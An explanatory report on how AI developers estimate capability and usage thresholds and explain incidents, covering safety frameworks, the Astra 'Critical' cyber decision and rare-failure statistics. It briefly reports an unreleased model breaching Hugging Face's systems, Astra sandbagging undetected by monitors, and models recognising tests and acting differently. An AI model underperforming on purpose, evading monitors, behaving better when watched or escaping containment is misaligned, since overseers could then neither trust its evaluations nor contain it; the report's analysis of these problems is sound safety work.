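# How AI developers estimate safe operating thresholds and attribute incidents to external causes

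## What is a safe operating threshold, and what is an external attribution?

A safe operating threshold is the level of capability or use above which one should expect an AI system to cause unacceptable harm under its present safeguards. Developers try to estimate this level before they release a system, because otherwise they would learn it only after harm occurs. An external attribution is an explanation that places the cause of a harmful event outside the developer's own work, with users, third parties, attackers or chance. A harmful event is evidence about whether the threshold estimate was right, but how the developer explains the event largely determines whether the estimate changes.

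### Capability and deployment

A safe operating threshold exists whether or not anyone knows where it lies, just as a bridge has a load at which it will fail regardless of the limit posted on its sign. The developer has only an estimate of the threshold, which can be too high or too low. The threshold can also change while the model stays the same. A filter that blocks dangerous requests raises it, and an attacker who finds a way around the filter lowers it again.

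One part of the threshold is what a model can do, such as find security flaws in software or guide a novice through laboratory work. Developers estimate this with tests. A rule-out test aims to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and its result is only as reliable as the elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's best performance. The other part is the deployment level: how many people use the system, for how long, in what settings and with what access.

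Whether a model is safe to operate depends on how many people use it and how well they catch its errors, as well as on its capability. Suppose a model gives a dangerously wrong answer to one in every 100,000 questions about medicine doses. A hospital group gives it to 100 trained pharmacists, who each ask ten questions a day, so they get one dangerous answer every 100 days. If they catch 99% of these, they miss one about every 27 years. Now suppose the developer opens the same model to 100 million members of the public, who also ask ten questions a day each but catch only half of the dangerous answers. The model then gives 10,000 dangerous answers a day, and people act on 5,000 of them.

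The number of users rose a millionfold, but the harm rose fifty-millionfold because the new users were also worse at spotting mistakes. A larger group is also more likely to include people who intend harm. If one person in a million wants to poison somebody, a group of 100 vetted pharmacists will almost certainly include none, while 100 million users will include about 100.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put the same idea into a formula for deliberate misuse. The expected yearly harm from one type of attack is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. They calculate how much AI adds to this total and multiply the result by an "exposure scalar" that depends on how the developer releases the model. The scalar is 1 when any customer can use the model through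 a public online service, falls below 1 when the developer restricts access, and can exceed 1 when anyone may download the model and remove its protections. Their values are illustrative, and they rate their evidence as weakest on the effect of release conditions, which is where the pharmacists and the public differ.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds and the protections each requires. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add protections or stop. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 12 companies had such a framework by late 2025, more than double the number a year earlier. Three companies' frameworks recur in most discussions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the oldest, dating from September 2023,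 and reached its ninth version in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was under revision in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers models from its laboratory, Google DeepMind.

These policies began as voluntary promises. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these policies for their own rules.

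A capability threshold is a line that the developer writes down, and crossing it triggers duties. It differs from a safe operating threshold because a model can cross it and still operate safely, provided that the protections hold or that few people have access. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of its framework's two levels and one that no earlier OpenAI model had met. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company responded by requiring stronger safeguards for release.

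Google's framework is based mainly on capability thresholds, but it also considers deployment. Google may give a model that has reached a threshold to a small number of trusted testers if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and it weighs the scope of a deployment when deciding whether to accept a misuse risk. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and gave it to a limited group, whose comments it planned to collect before a general release. Anthropic's written policy goes further, with a column headed "Capability or usage threshold". One entry covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Such systems need only moderate abilities for independent action and subterfuge to meet the threshold, so a company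 could reach it by relying more on an existing model and giving it more access.

Developers and legislators also disagree about what harm is unacceptable. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The California and New York laws, as Anterola and colleagues summarise them, set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people or more than one billion dollars. An event that killed 200 people would meet the laws' threshold but not OpenAI's. The medicine model harms people one at a time, and a policy written for catastrophes could easily fail to cover such harm.

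### Incidents and attributions

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, a pharmacist has a near miss when they notice a tenfold overdose on the screen and correct it, and probably nobody outside the pharmacy hears of it. Some events are both incidents and near misses. A model that breaks out of a test environment and damages nothing has acted outside its bounds and could have caused serious harm.

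An internal attribution places the cause of an incident in the developer's model, training, testing or decisions, while an external attribution places it outside the developer. In July 2026, for example, one of OpenAI's unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the incident showed why OpenAI should not rely on sandboxing (sealing a model off from other computers) alone. That places at least part of the cause in OpenAI's own containment. An external attribution could have placed the cause in Hugging Face's defences instead.

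The line between internal and external causes is not always clear. If a contractor sets up a test wrongly, blaming the contractor counts as an external attribution because the contractor is a third party, but the developer chose the contractor and could have checked the work.

Psychologists have studied such explanations since the mid-twentieth century under the name attribution theory. In *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), Fritz Heider treated ordinary people as amateur scientists who explain an action either by something in the person, such as ability or effort, or by something in the surroundings, such as luck or the difficulty of the task. The distinction between internal and external attribution comes from this book.

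In *Attribution Theory in Social Psychology* (1967), Harold Kelley proposed that people attribute an event to an internal or external cause by looking at what varies together with it. To apply his method to a dangerous answer from the medicine model, a developer would check whether other companies' models fail on the same question, whether this model fails for many users, and whether it fails again when the user repeats the question. If only this model fails, and does so repeatedly and for many people, the fault probably lies in the model. If every model fails on this question and on few others, the question is more likely the cause. Unlike Kelley's everyday observer, AI developers can also use resampling, which means re-running the model from a point in the recorded episode, often with the evidence changed, to see whether it acts differently. But a few re-runs can mislead, because a model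 that errs once in 100,000 answers will pass almost any small repeat test, and its failure will look like bad luck.

Kelley later added a discounting principle, under which people give less weight to one cause when another plausible cause is present. When people learn that a malicious user was involved, they see a weak filter as less of a cause, even if both were necessary for the harm.

Bernard Weiner's *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* (1985) also classifies perceived causes by whether they are stable over time and whether anyone can control them. On his account, stability shapes expectations. A student who blames a failed exam on a fire alarm expects to pass the next one, but a student who blames a permanently harsh examiner does not, though both causes are external. Similarly, a developer that blames an incident on a freak power cut has little reason to change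 its estimate of the safe threshold. If it blames careless users, the cause will persist, and a threshold that is safe only without careless users is too high for the public.

People tend to credit their successes to themselves and blame their failures on circumstances, a pattern called self-serving attribution. *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Amy Mezulis and colleagues, 2004) pooled 266 studies and found a large average effect. The cause of this bias is less settled. In *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality* (1975), Dale Miller and Michael Ross argued that much of the evidence then available could be explained without a wish to protect one's pride. People usually intend and expect to succeed, so a success looks like the result of their efforts and a failure looks like an interruption from outside. A developer that has tested a model carefully also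 expects it to behave, so it could sincerely blame outsiders if the model fails. However, these were mostly studies of individuals, and a company must also consider its lawyers, customers and investors.

### Cause, remedy and blame

In arguments about incidents, people often confuse three things: a cause without which the event would not have happened, the cause most worth fixing, and legal or moral blame. Suppose a father asks the medicine model for a child's dose. He types the child's weight in pounds, the model treats the number as kilograms, and the child falls ill.

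Lawyers call a cause without which the event would not have happened a "but-for" cause. The father's slip passes this test. So does the model's failure to ask about the unit, and so does the developer's decision to offer a pharmacists' tool to the public. Take away any of them and the child stays well. "The user caused it" and "the developer caused it" are therefore both true, and proving one does nothing to refute the other. (The test has a known gap: where either of two faults would have been enough by itself, neither passes.)

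The cause most worth fixing depends on who can act. R. G. Collingwood, in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), described a car that skids on a bend and overturns. The cause is excessive speed for the driver, the road surface for the county surveyor, and the car's design for the manufacturer. He held that the cause, for each person, is the condition that person can produce or prevent. By this rule, an AI developer should look first at its own work even when outsiders contributed, because it can make the model ask "pounds or kilograms?" but cannot stop fathers from mistyping.

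Blame depends instead on what each party knew, what duties each had, and what each could reasonably foresee. Assigning blame can draw attention away from the best remedy. A thief who walks through an unlocked door is guilty, but the owner still needs a lock. Similarly, a developer may show that an attacker is guilty and still have the wrong threshold.

### The hypothesis and its rival

The hypothesis is that a developer sets its threshold too high and, when harm appears at a level of capability or use it had judged safe, blames an external cause instead of lowering the threshold. Suppose the developer of the medicine model believes it is safe for 100 million users when the true figure is one million. Poisonings begin at five million. The developer concludes that the public is careless, publishes a warning and keeps growing. It then takes each new poisoning as further evidence of carelessness.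 Economists have a formal model of this kind of error, called misguided learning, in which a person who is wrong about one thing blames bad results on another, and so becomes more wrong about the second.

Each step in that chain could fail. The threshold may have been right, and the incident may have been a rare event that the developer had allowed for. A developer may also publicly blame an outsider and still lower its limits. Written policies also change, as Anthropic's nine versions in under three years show, although a new version can loosen a commitment as well as tighten it.

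The rival view is that many incidents do have outside causes, and that developers often name those causes because they are the true ones. People attack AI systems constantly and with skill. Bengio and colleagues cite one project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks of a single type, in which specially written inputs bypass a model's safeguards. They also point out that once a model is free to download, others can modify it without the original developer's oversight. A developer that took the blame for all such incidents could restrict a useful model without closing the actual route of attack.

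The rival view is most convincing when the outside cause was real and is unlikely to return. It is less convincing when the cause is attackers who are always present. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers who get ten attempts still bypass safeguards about half the time. A developer can correctly attribute an incident to such an attacker and still have set its threshold too high, because attackers can also use a publicly released model.

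## How do developers estimate when a model's capabilities become dangerous?

A developer's estimate begins with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, by what steps and with what result. From this the developer writes a capability threshold. It then runs rule-out tests on each new model, with as much elicitation as it can afford. If the model does well, the developer may also run trials to measure how much the model helps novices, and ask outside experts for their judgement. Finally, its senior staff decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the protections are strong enough. (Developers also draw conclusions from how many people have used a system without an incident, which is a separate method.)

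### Threat models and threshold wording

Suppose the threat model is a criminal with little training who wants to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. The criminal has to get into the network, move from one computer to another, reach the patient records and lock them. The developer can then test how much the model helps with each step. A model that writes convincing emails helps the criminal get in, but the attack will still fail if the criminal cannot complete the other steps.

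*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of eight companies and concluded that such thresholds typically lack grounding in specific threat models. Meta's is among the more specific. One of its scenarios is a model that automatically finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. Magic, a smaller AI company, used a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to discover a new flaw.

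OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have worded their cyber thresholds quite differently, as Anterola and colleagues show by setting the texts side by side:

| Policy | What counts as dangerous cyber ability |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a broad goal |
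| Google, September 2025 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | Undecided |
| Anthropic, from February 2026 | No cyber threshold |

OpenAI defines its thresholds by what the model can do, while Google defines its threshold by the harm that would follow. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google's threshold, for example if few attackers were likely to use it. OpenAI can check whether a model has reached its thresholds mainly by testing it, but Google also has to estimate how attackers would behave and how much damage they would do without AI.

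Anthropic never settled on a cyber threshold. In October 2024, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company wrote that cyber operations "require significant investigation". By May 2025 its policy listed the kinds of attack the company was worried about, such as long, hard-to-detect intrusions, but added that the exact threshold and protections were not yet clear. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no cyber entry, and neither does *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), published in July. Anthropic's announcement of Version 3.0 in February explains several other changes but not why it dropped the cyber entry.

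The difference had consequences in April 2026, when both companies released models with similar skills. OpenAI classed its GPT-5.5 as "High", which triggered extra safeguards and a programme of restricted access for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the main test that Anterola and colleagues use, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the model triggered nothing under it. Anthropic still released a safer version of Mythos in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, and its head of product management called the company "deliberately more conservative" about that release. But Anthropic made that choice case by case, so outsiders had no rule to check it against.

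Anthropic has also reworded thresholds as its models approached them. In February 2026, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered any model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team of experts. In April, as Anterola and colleagues report, Anthropic wrote that many models already did this if the wording was read literally, but that the literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind. The following month it made the threshold harder to reach by requiring that the model substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but also easier to reach by lowering the harm in question from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July, and wrote that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

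A developer that rewrites a threshold when a model reaches it may be correcting a bad definition or avoiding an inconvenient result. Outsiders could more easily tell which if companies stated how much risk they will accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable meaning. The scores apply only to the written frameworks, and a company may be more careful in practice than its framework requires.

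### Calculating expected harm

A word such as "severe" is easier to check once someone turns it into a number. The formula that Anterola and colleagues propose does this by comparing the expected harm with and without AI:

Added harm = s × [(N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)]

As before, N is the number of attempts, P is the chance of success, h is the harm from each success, and s is the exposure scalar (1 for open public access). Subscript 1 means with AI, and subscript 0 means without it.

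Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at one type of attack, and each success costs the victim $1 million. Without AI, 1% of attempts succeed, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. A new model raises the success rate to 2%, which adds another $10 million. If the developer restricts access so that only a tenth of the attempts can use the model, the added harm falls to $1 million.

The model could also lead more people to try. If attempts rise to 3,000 and the success rate rises to 2%, the expected harm is $60 million, of which the model added $50 million. No test of the model alone would reveal the rise in attempts, because that depends on what criminals decide to do.

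The formula estimates an attack's chance of success by multiplying together the chances of completing each step. If an attack has five steps and the criminal has even odds at each, about 3% of attempts succeed. A model that raises the odds to 70% at every step raises the overall chance to about 17%, more than five times as high. A model that helps with only one step can at most double the overall chance, even if it makes that step certain. This limit matters most for biological weapons, where several of the hardest steps require physical materials or hands-on skill, and written advice helps less.

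Anterola and colleagues estimate that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of cyber harm a year. A developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep that harm below $1 billion. These numbers are rough because they start from an estimate of $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and because the researchers chose many of the other values themselves.

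They also leave out the benefit to defenders who use the same model. About 73% of the added harm comes from common attacks such as phishing, where they think defenders' AI is most advanced. If defenders prevented all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain. That supports restricting a model of this kind if their estimate for the more skilled attacks is at least roughly right. They propose the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, but the estimate does not show whether any company's restrictions achieve it.

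### Rule-out tests and elicitation

Developers can test the chance of success more easily than the other quantities in the formula. The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can take over a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o, tested with a small computing budget, completed fewer than two steps on average. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had taken over the whole network in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

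A few failures are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A model that succeeds one time in five, as GPT-5.5 appeared to, would still fail every attempt in a ten-attempt test about 11% of the time. Mythos Preview scored three out of ten in an earlier report by the same institute, half its later result.

The result also depends on how much computing the testers use. In the simulated network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by as much as 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker who uses more computing than the tester could therefore get further, so Anterola and colleagues want every threshold to specify a computing budget. Safety training also makes capabilities harder to measure, because a model that refuses a task can look unable to do it. To avoid this, developers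 test a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set two fixed numbers to allow for tests that failed to draw out a model's full capabilities. It called for spending 1% of a model's training compute on elicitation, and for a sixfold margin of compute between the models tested and the danger level. Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024 because the science was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. Evidence from 2023 suggested that a sixfold margin might be too small. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues studied improvements made after training, such as giving a model tools or better prompts. Most raised test performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase.

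Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. A saturated test, on which models score too close to the maximum to be told apart, can mislead in either direction. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. It can no longer argue strongly that the models are safe, but the results don't prove that they are dangerous either. A developer that treats a pass as proof of danger will overestimate the danger, while one that waits for better evidence may underestimate it. Anthropic notes that slow studies often finish after a more powerful model is available.

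Models can also recognise when they are being tested, and a model that hides its ability will seem less capable than it is. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without the company's monitors noticing. This finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows that Astra can do this, not that it tends to.

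Clues in a test can make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test in which a model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell the model how many correct answers there were, but a label in the test software contained the words "single_true", and some versions of the model worked out from it that there was only one.

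### Trials with novices and expert judgement

Developers run uplift trials to measure how much a model would help a person, which even an accurate test score does not show. In these trials, one group works with the model and a similar group works without it. In May 2025, Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with its model Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold, so it added stronger protections.

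Someone with a written plan for a weapon may still be unable to build it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial that Anthropic supported, therefore tested 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. All of them attempted harmless tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

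That result weakens the case that the models of mid-2025 had made novices dangerous, but it does not settle the question, because too few people finished the sequence (four or five in each group) to reveal a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

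When neither tests nor trials give a clear limit, developers ask experts to choose one. To judge whether Astra could help an expert design a new biological threat, OpenAI used several tests based on unpublished laboratory data. In one, the model predicts how changes to a human protein affect its function. OpenAI set the danger level at a score of 0.60, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI calls the level preliminary and says it was difficult to set. The level is an informed opinion, and nobody has observed that harm begins at 0.60, so the gap between the two scores doesn't establish how far Astra is from being dangerous.

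### The Astra decision

OpenAI combined internal tests with expert assessments to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities. After several days of this work, it concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at the "High" level.

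OpenAI did not claim in the announcement that Astra had crossed the threshold, but it acted on the possibility. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and monitored all the rest. It had already tightened its training controls after the Hugging Face intrusion, which did not involve Astra. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release.

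Over the next three and a half weeks, OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws in a browser's code into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score overstated Astra's ability, because the model might have seen the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did far better on these than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

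OpenAI's security experts then set Astra to attack widely used software, including a browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours Astra broke out of the browser's protections, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours. Elicitation can greatly affect the results, since a test that stopped after one day would have recorded a failure on the browser.

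The evidence was mixed. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest real-world challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the most difficult category. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems", or new kinds of attack on hardened targets. A company could have argued against the label by citing Irregular's results and saying that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems, but OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had met the threshold.

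OpenAI released Astra two days later, after an internal safety group had made a recommendation and the company's leaders had decided that the protections were sufficient. In a test that used known methods of getting around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI had to add protections because of the "Critical" label, but it judged for itself both that the label applied and that the protections were enough.

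### Checking the evidence from outside

External reviewers can check whether a company's conclusion follows from its evidence. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

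Much of the argument relied on a survey of how Anthropic's own staff used the model. METR criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its earlier research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could automate all of it.

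METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it also relied on its own later tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. Anthropic's estimate was probably right, although the reasons it gave were poor. Poor reasoning can still lead to a correct estimate when a model is far below a threshold, but the same methods would be much less reliable for a model close to one.

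### How far off have estimates been?

Few forecasts of dangerous capabilities have both a date and a known outcome, which are needed to check them fairly. One of the clearest examples comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. Most of the experts expected that an AI model would first match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems after 2030. When the institute and its partner SecureBio tested existing models, they found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had probably already done so.

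The experts had therefore placed the event at least five years too late. The median expert also put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once a model reached that level on the test. Nobody can yet check the 1.5% figure, because even if it is correct, most years would pass without such an epidemic. The laboratory trial, which took place a few months after o3's release, offers some indirect evidence. It found no clear benefit to novices from the models then available, so the experts may have overestimated how much reaching that level would add to the risk.

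The best-known overestimate dates from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It first released a version less than a tenth of the full size, then larger ones in May and August. When it released the full model in November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

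The delay probably did little to prevent harm. Two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy of the full GPT-2 model in August, and the widespread abuse that OpenAI feared did not follow. However, OpenAI had described its decision as an experiment, and a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to be small. The delay also gave outside researchers time to study how to detect the model's writing.

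Anthropic has also reported overestimating the danger of a capability. Its 2023 policy required stronger protections for a model that could copy itself and survive independently online. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it originally described, did not justify those protections. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching it prompts further tests and faster work on stronger protections, but does not automatically require those protections.

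These cases are too few to give an average error, but they suggest that people can underestimate how quickly a model will gain an ability and then overestimate how much harm the ability will cause. If so, a developer cannot correct its estimates simply by making all of them more cautious or all of them less cautious. It needs separate evidence on how fast abilities are growing and how much they help people who intend harm.

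### The case for setting thresholds low

When a developer is unsure whether a model is dangerous, the usual argument for a low threshold is that a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, L the harm it would cause without extra protections, and C the cost of those protections. If the protections would prevent the harm, they are worth adding when p × L is greater than C, or p is greater than C/L. For example, if the protections cost $10 million and the harm would be $1 billion, they are worth adding once the chance of danger exceeds 1%.

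A developer that follows this rule will raise many false alarms. Among models with a 1% chance of being dangerous, 99 in 100 will turn out to be safe, but the precaution will still have been worthwhile on average. GPT-2's harmlessness therefore does not by itself prove that OpenAI was wrong to hold it back. Stelling and colleagues call for safety margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A margin is especially useful if weak elicitation has missed some of a model's abilities.

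Besides leading to unnecessary protections, frequent false alarms make a developer less credible. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that a precautionary decision made under uncertainty gave it only a weak case. People who have heard several false warnings may also take the next one less seriously, even if it is correct.

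Protections also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity. Even a fairly accurate filter can block many legitimate requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 95% of attacks but wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 95 attacks and about 10,000 ordinary requests.

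Some of those people will be defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix their own weaknesses. If a hospital's security team cannot use the model to find a flaw, and a criminal later finds it by other means, the resulting harm is part of C, the cost of the precaution. A developer that leaves it out will set its threshold too low.

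## How do developers estimate how much use a system can bear before harm appears?

A model that falls below every capability threshold can still do serious harm if millions of people use it, even if it rarely fails. To estimate how much use is safe, a developer needs to know how often the model fails. But tests are usually thousands of times smaller than deployments, so a test for a rare failure will often find none. The developer then has to estimate how high the failure rate could be, given that the test found no failures.

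### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model has the same small chance, p, of failing in every conversation, and each conversation is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n conversations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains is the one for which

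(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p is about 3, and the upper limit on p is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, for samples larger than 30, as a caution against reading too much into a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can conclude only that the risk of death is probably below 3%.

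If a developer runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At 100 million conversations a day, that allows up to 30,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need to run 300 million test conversations without a failure, as many as the deployment produces in three days.

The true rate could be far below the upper limit, which is not a best estimate. A best estimate depends on what the developer believed before the test. If the developer starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, 10,000 conversations without a failure give an average estimate of about one failure in 10,000. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, gives about one in 20,000, although both are meant to be neutral.

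*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information instead, and warns that upper limits can lead to poor decisions later. Suppose an old filter let through one attack in 10,000 tests, and a new one has let through none in 1,000. The upper limits on their failure rates are about 0.05% and 0.3%. A developer that compared only these limits would keep the old filter, even with good engineering reasons to think the new one was better.

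### What breaks the calculation

The most important assumption is that the test conversations resemble the real ones. If pharmacists test the medicine model from the earlier example, they will type weights in the right units and ask about drugs they know. If they find no failures, that is weak evidence that the model is safe for a frightened parent. The 3/n limit applies only to the kind of conversation that the developer sampled.

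Even a random sample can miss failures that occur only in a small share of conversations. Suppose 1% of real conversations are very long, and the model fails only in those. A random sample of 10,000 conversations will contain about 100 long ones. If the model fails in none of them, the upper limit on the failure rate in long conversations is 3%, a hundred times the limit for all conversations.

The conversations must also be independent. If a developer produces 10,000 test conversations by varying the wording of 50 scenarios, the model may handle every version of a scenario the same way. In the worst case, the test provides only as much evidence as 50 conversations, and the upper limit is 6%. Missed failures also raise the upper limit. It doubles if the person or program checking the answers spots only half of the bad ones.

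Models can often tell a test from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more tests of the same kind will not correct the estimate.

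### Forecasting from small tests to large deployments

The rule of three considers only whether the model failed in each test conversation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also measure how close the model came to failing on each test question. A model that refuses to explain how to make chlorine gas might still explain it once in 10,000 attempts at the same question. They call this chance the question's elicitation probability. A few questions have much higher elicitation probabilities than others, and at a large scale they often account for most of the risk.

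The method forecasts the highest elicitation probability that will occur when people ask many more questions than the test did. It converts each elicitation probability, p, into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of questions in the deployment.

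For example, suppose the worst of 100 questions has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Written as a power of ten, the probability's exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If the scores follow a straight line, the exponent will shrink by another third each time the number of questions rises tenfold.

| Number of questions | Highest elicitation probability |
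|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) |

A developer that tested only 1,000 questions, and asked each one once, would probably have seen no failures and no sign of this trend.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 questions for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with results from up to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst question was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. But some errors were very large, and the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50.

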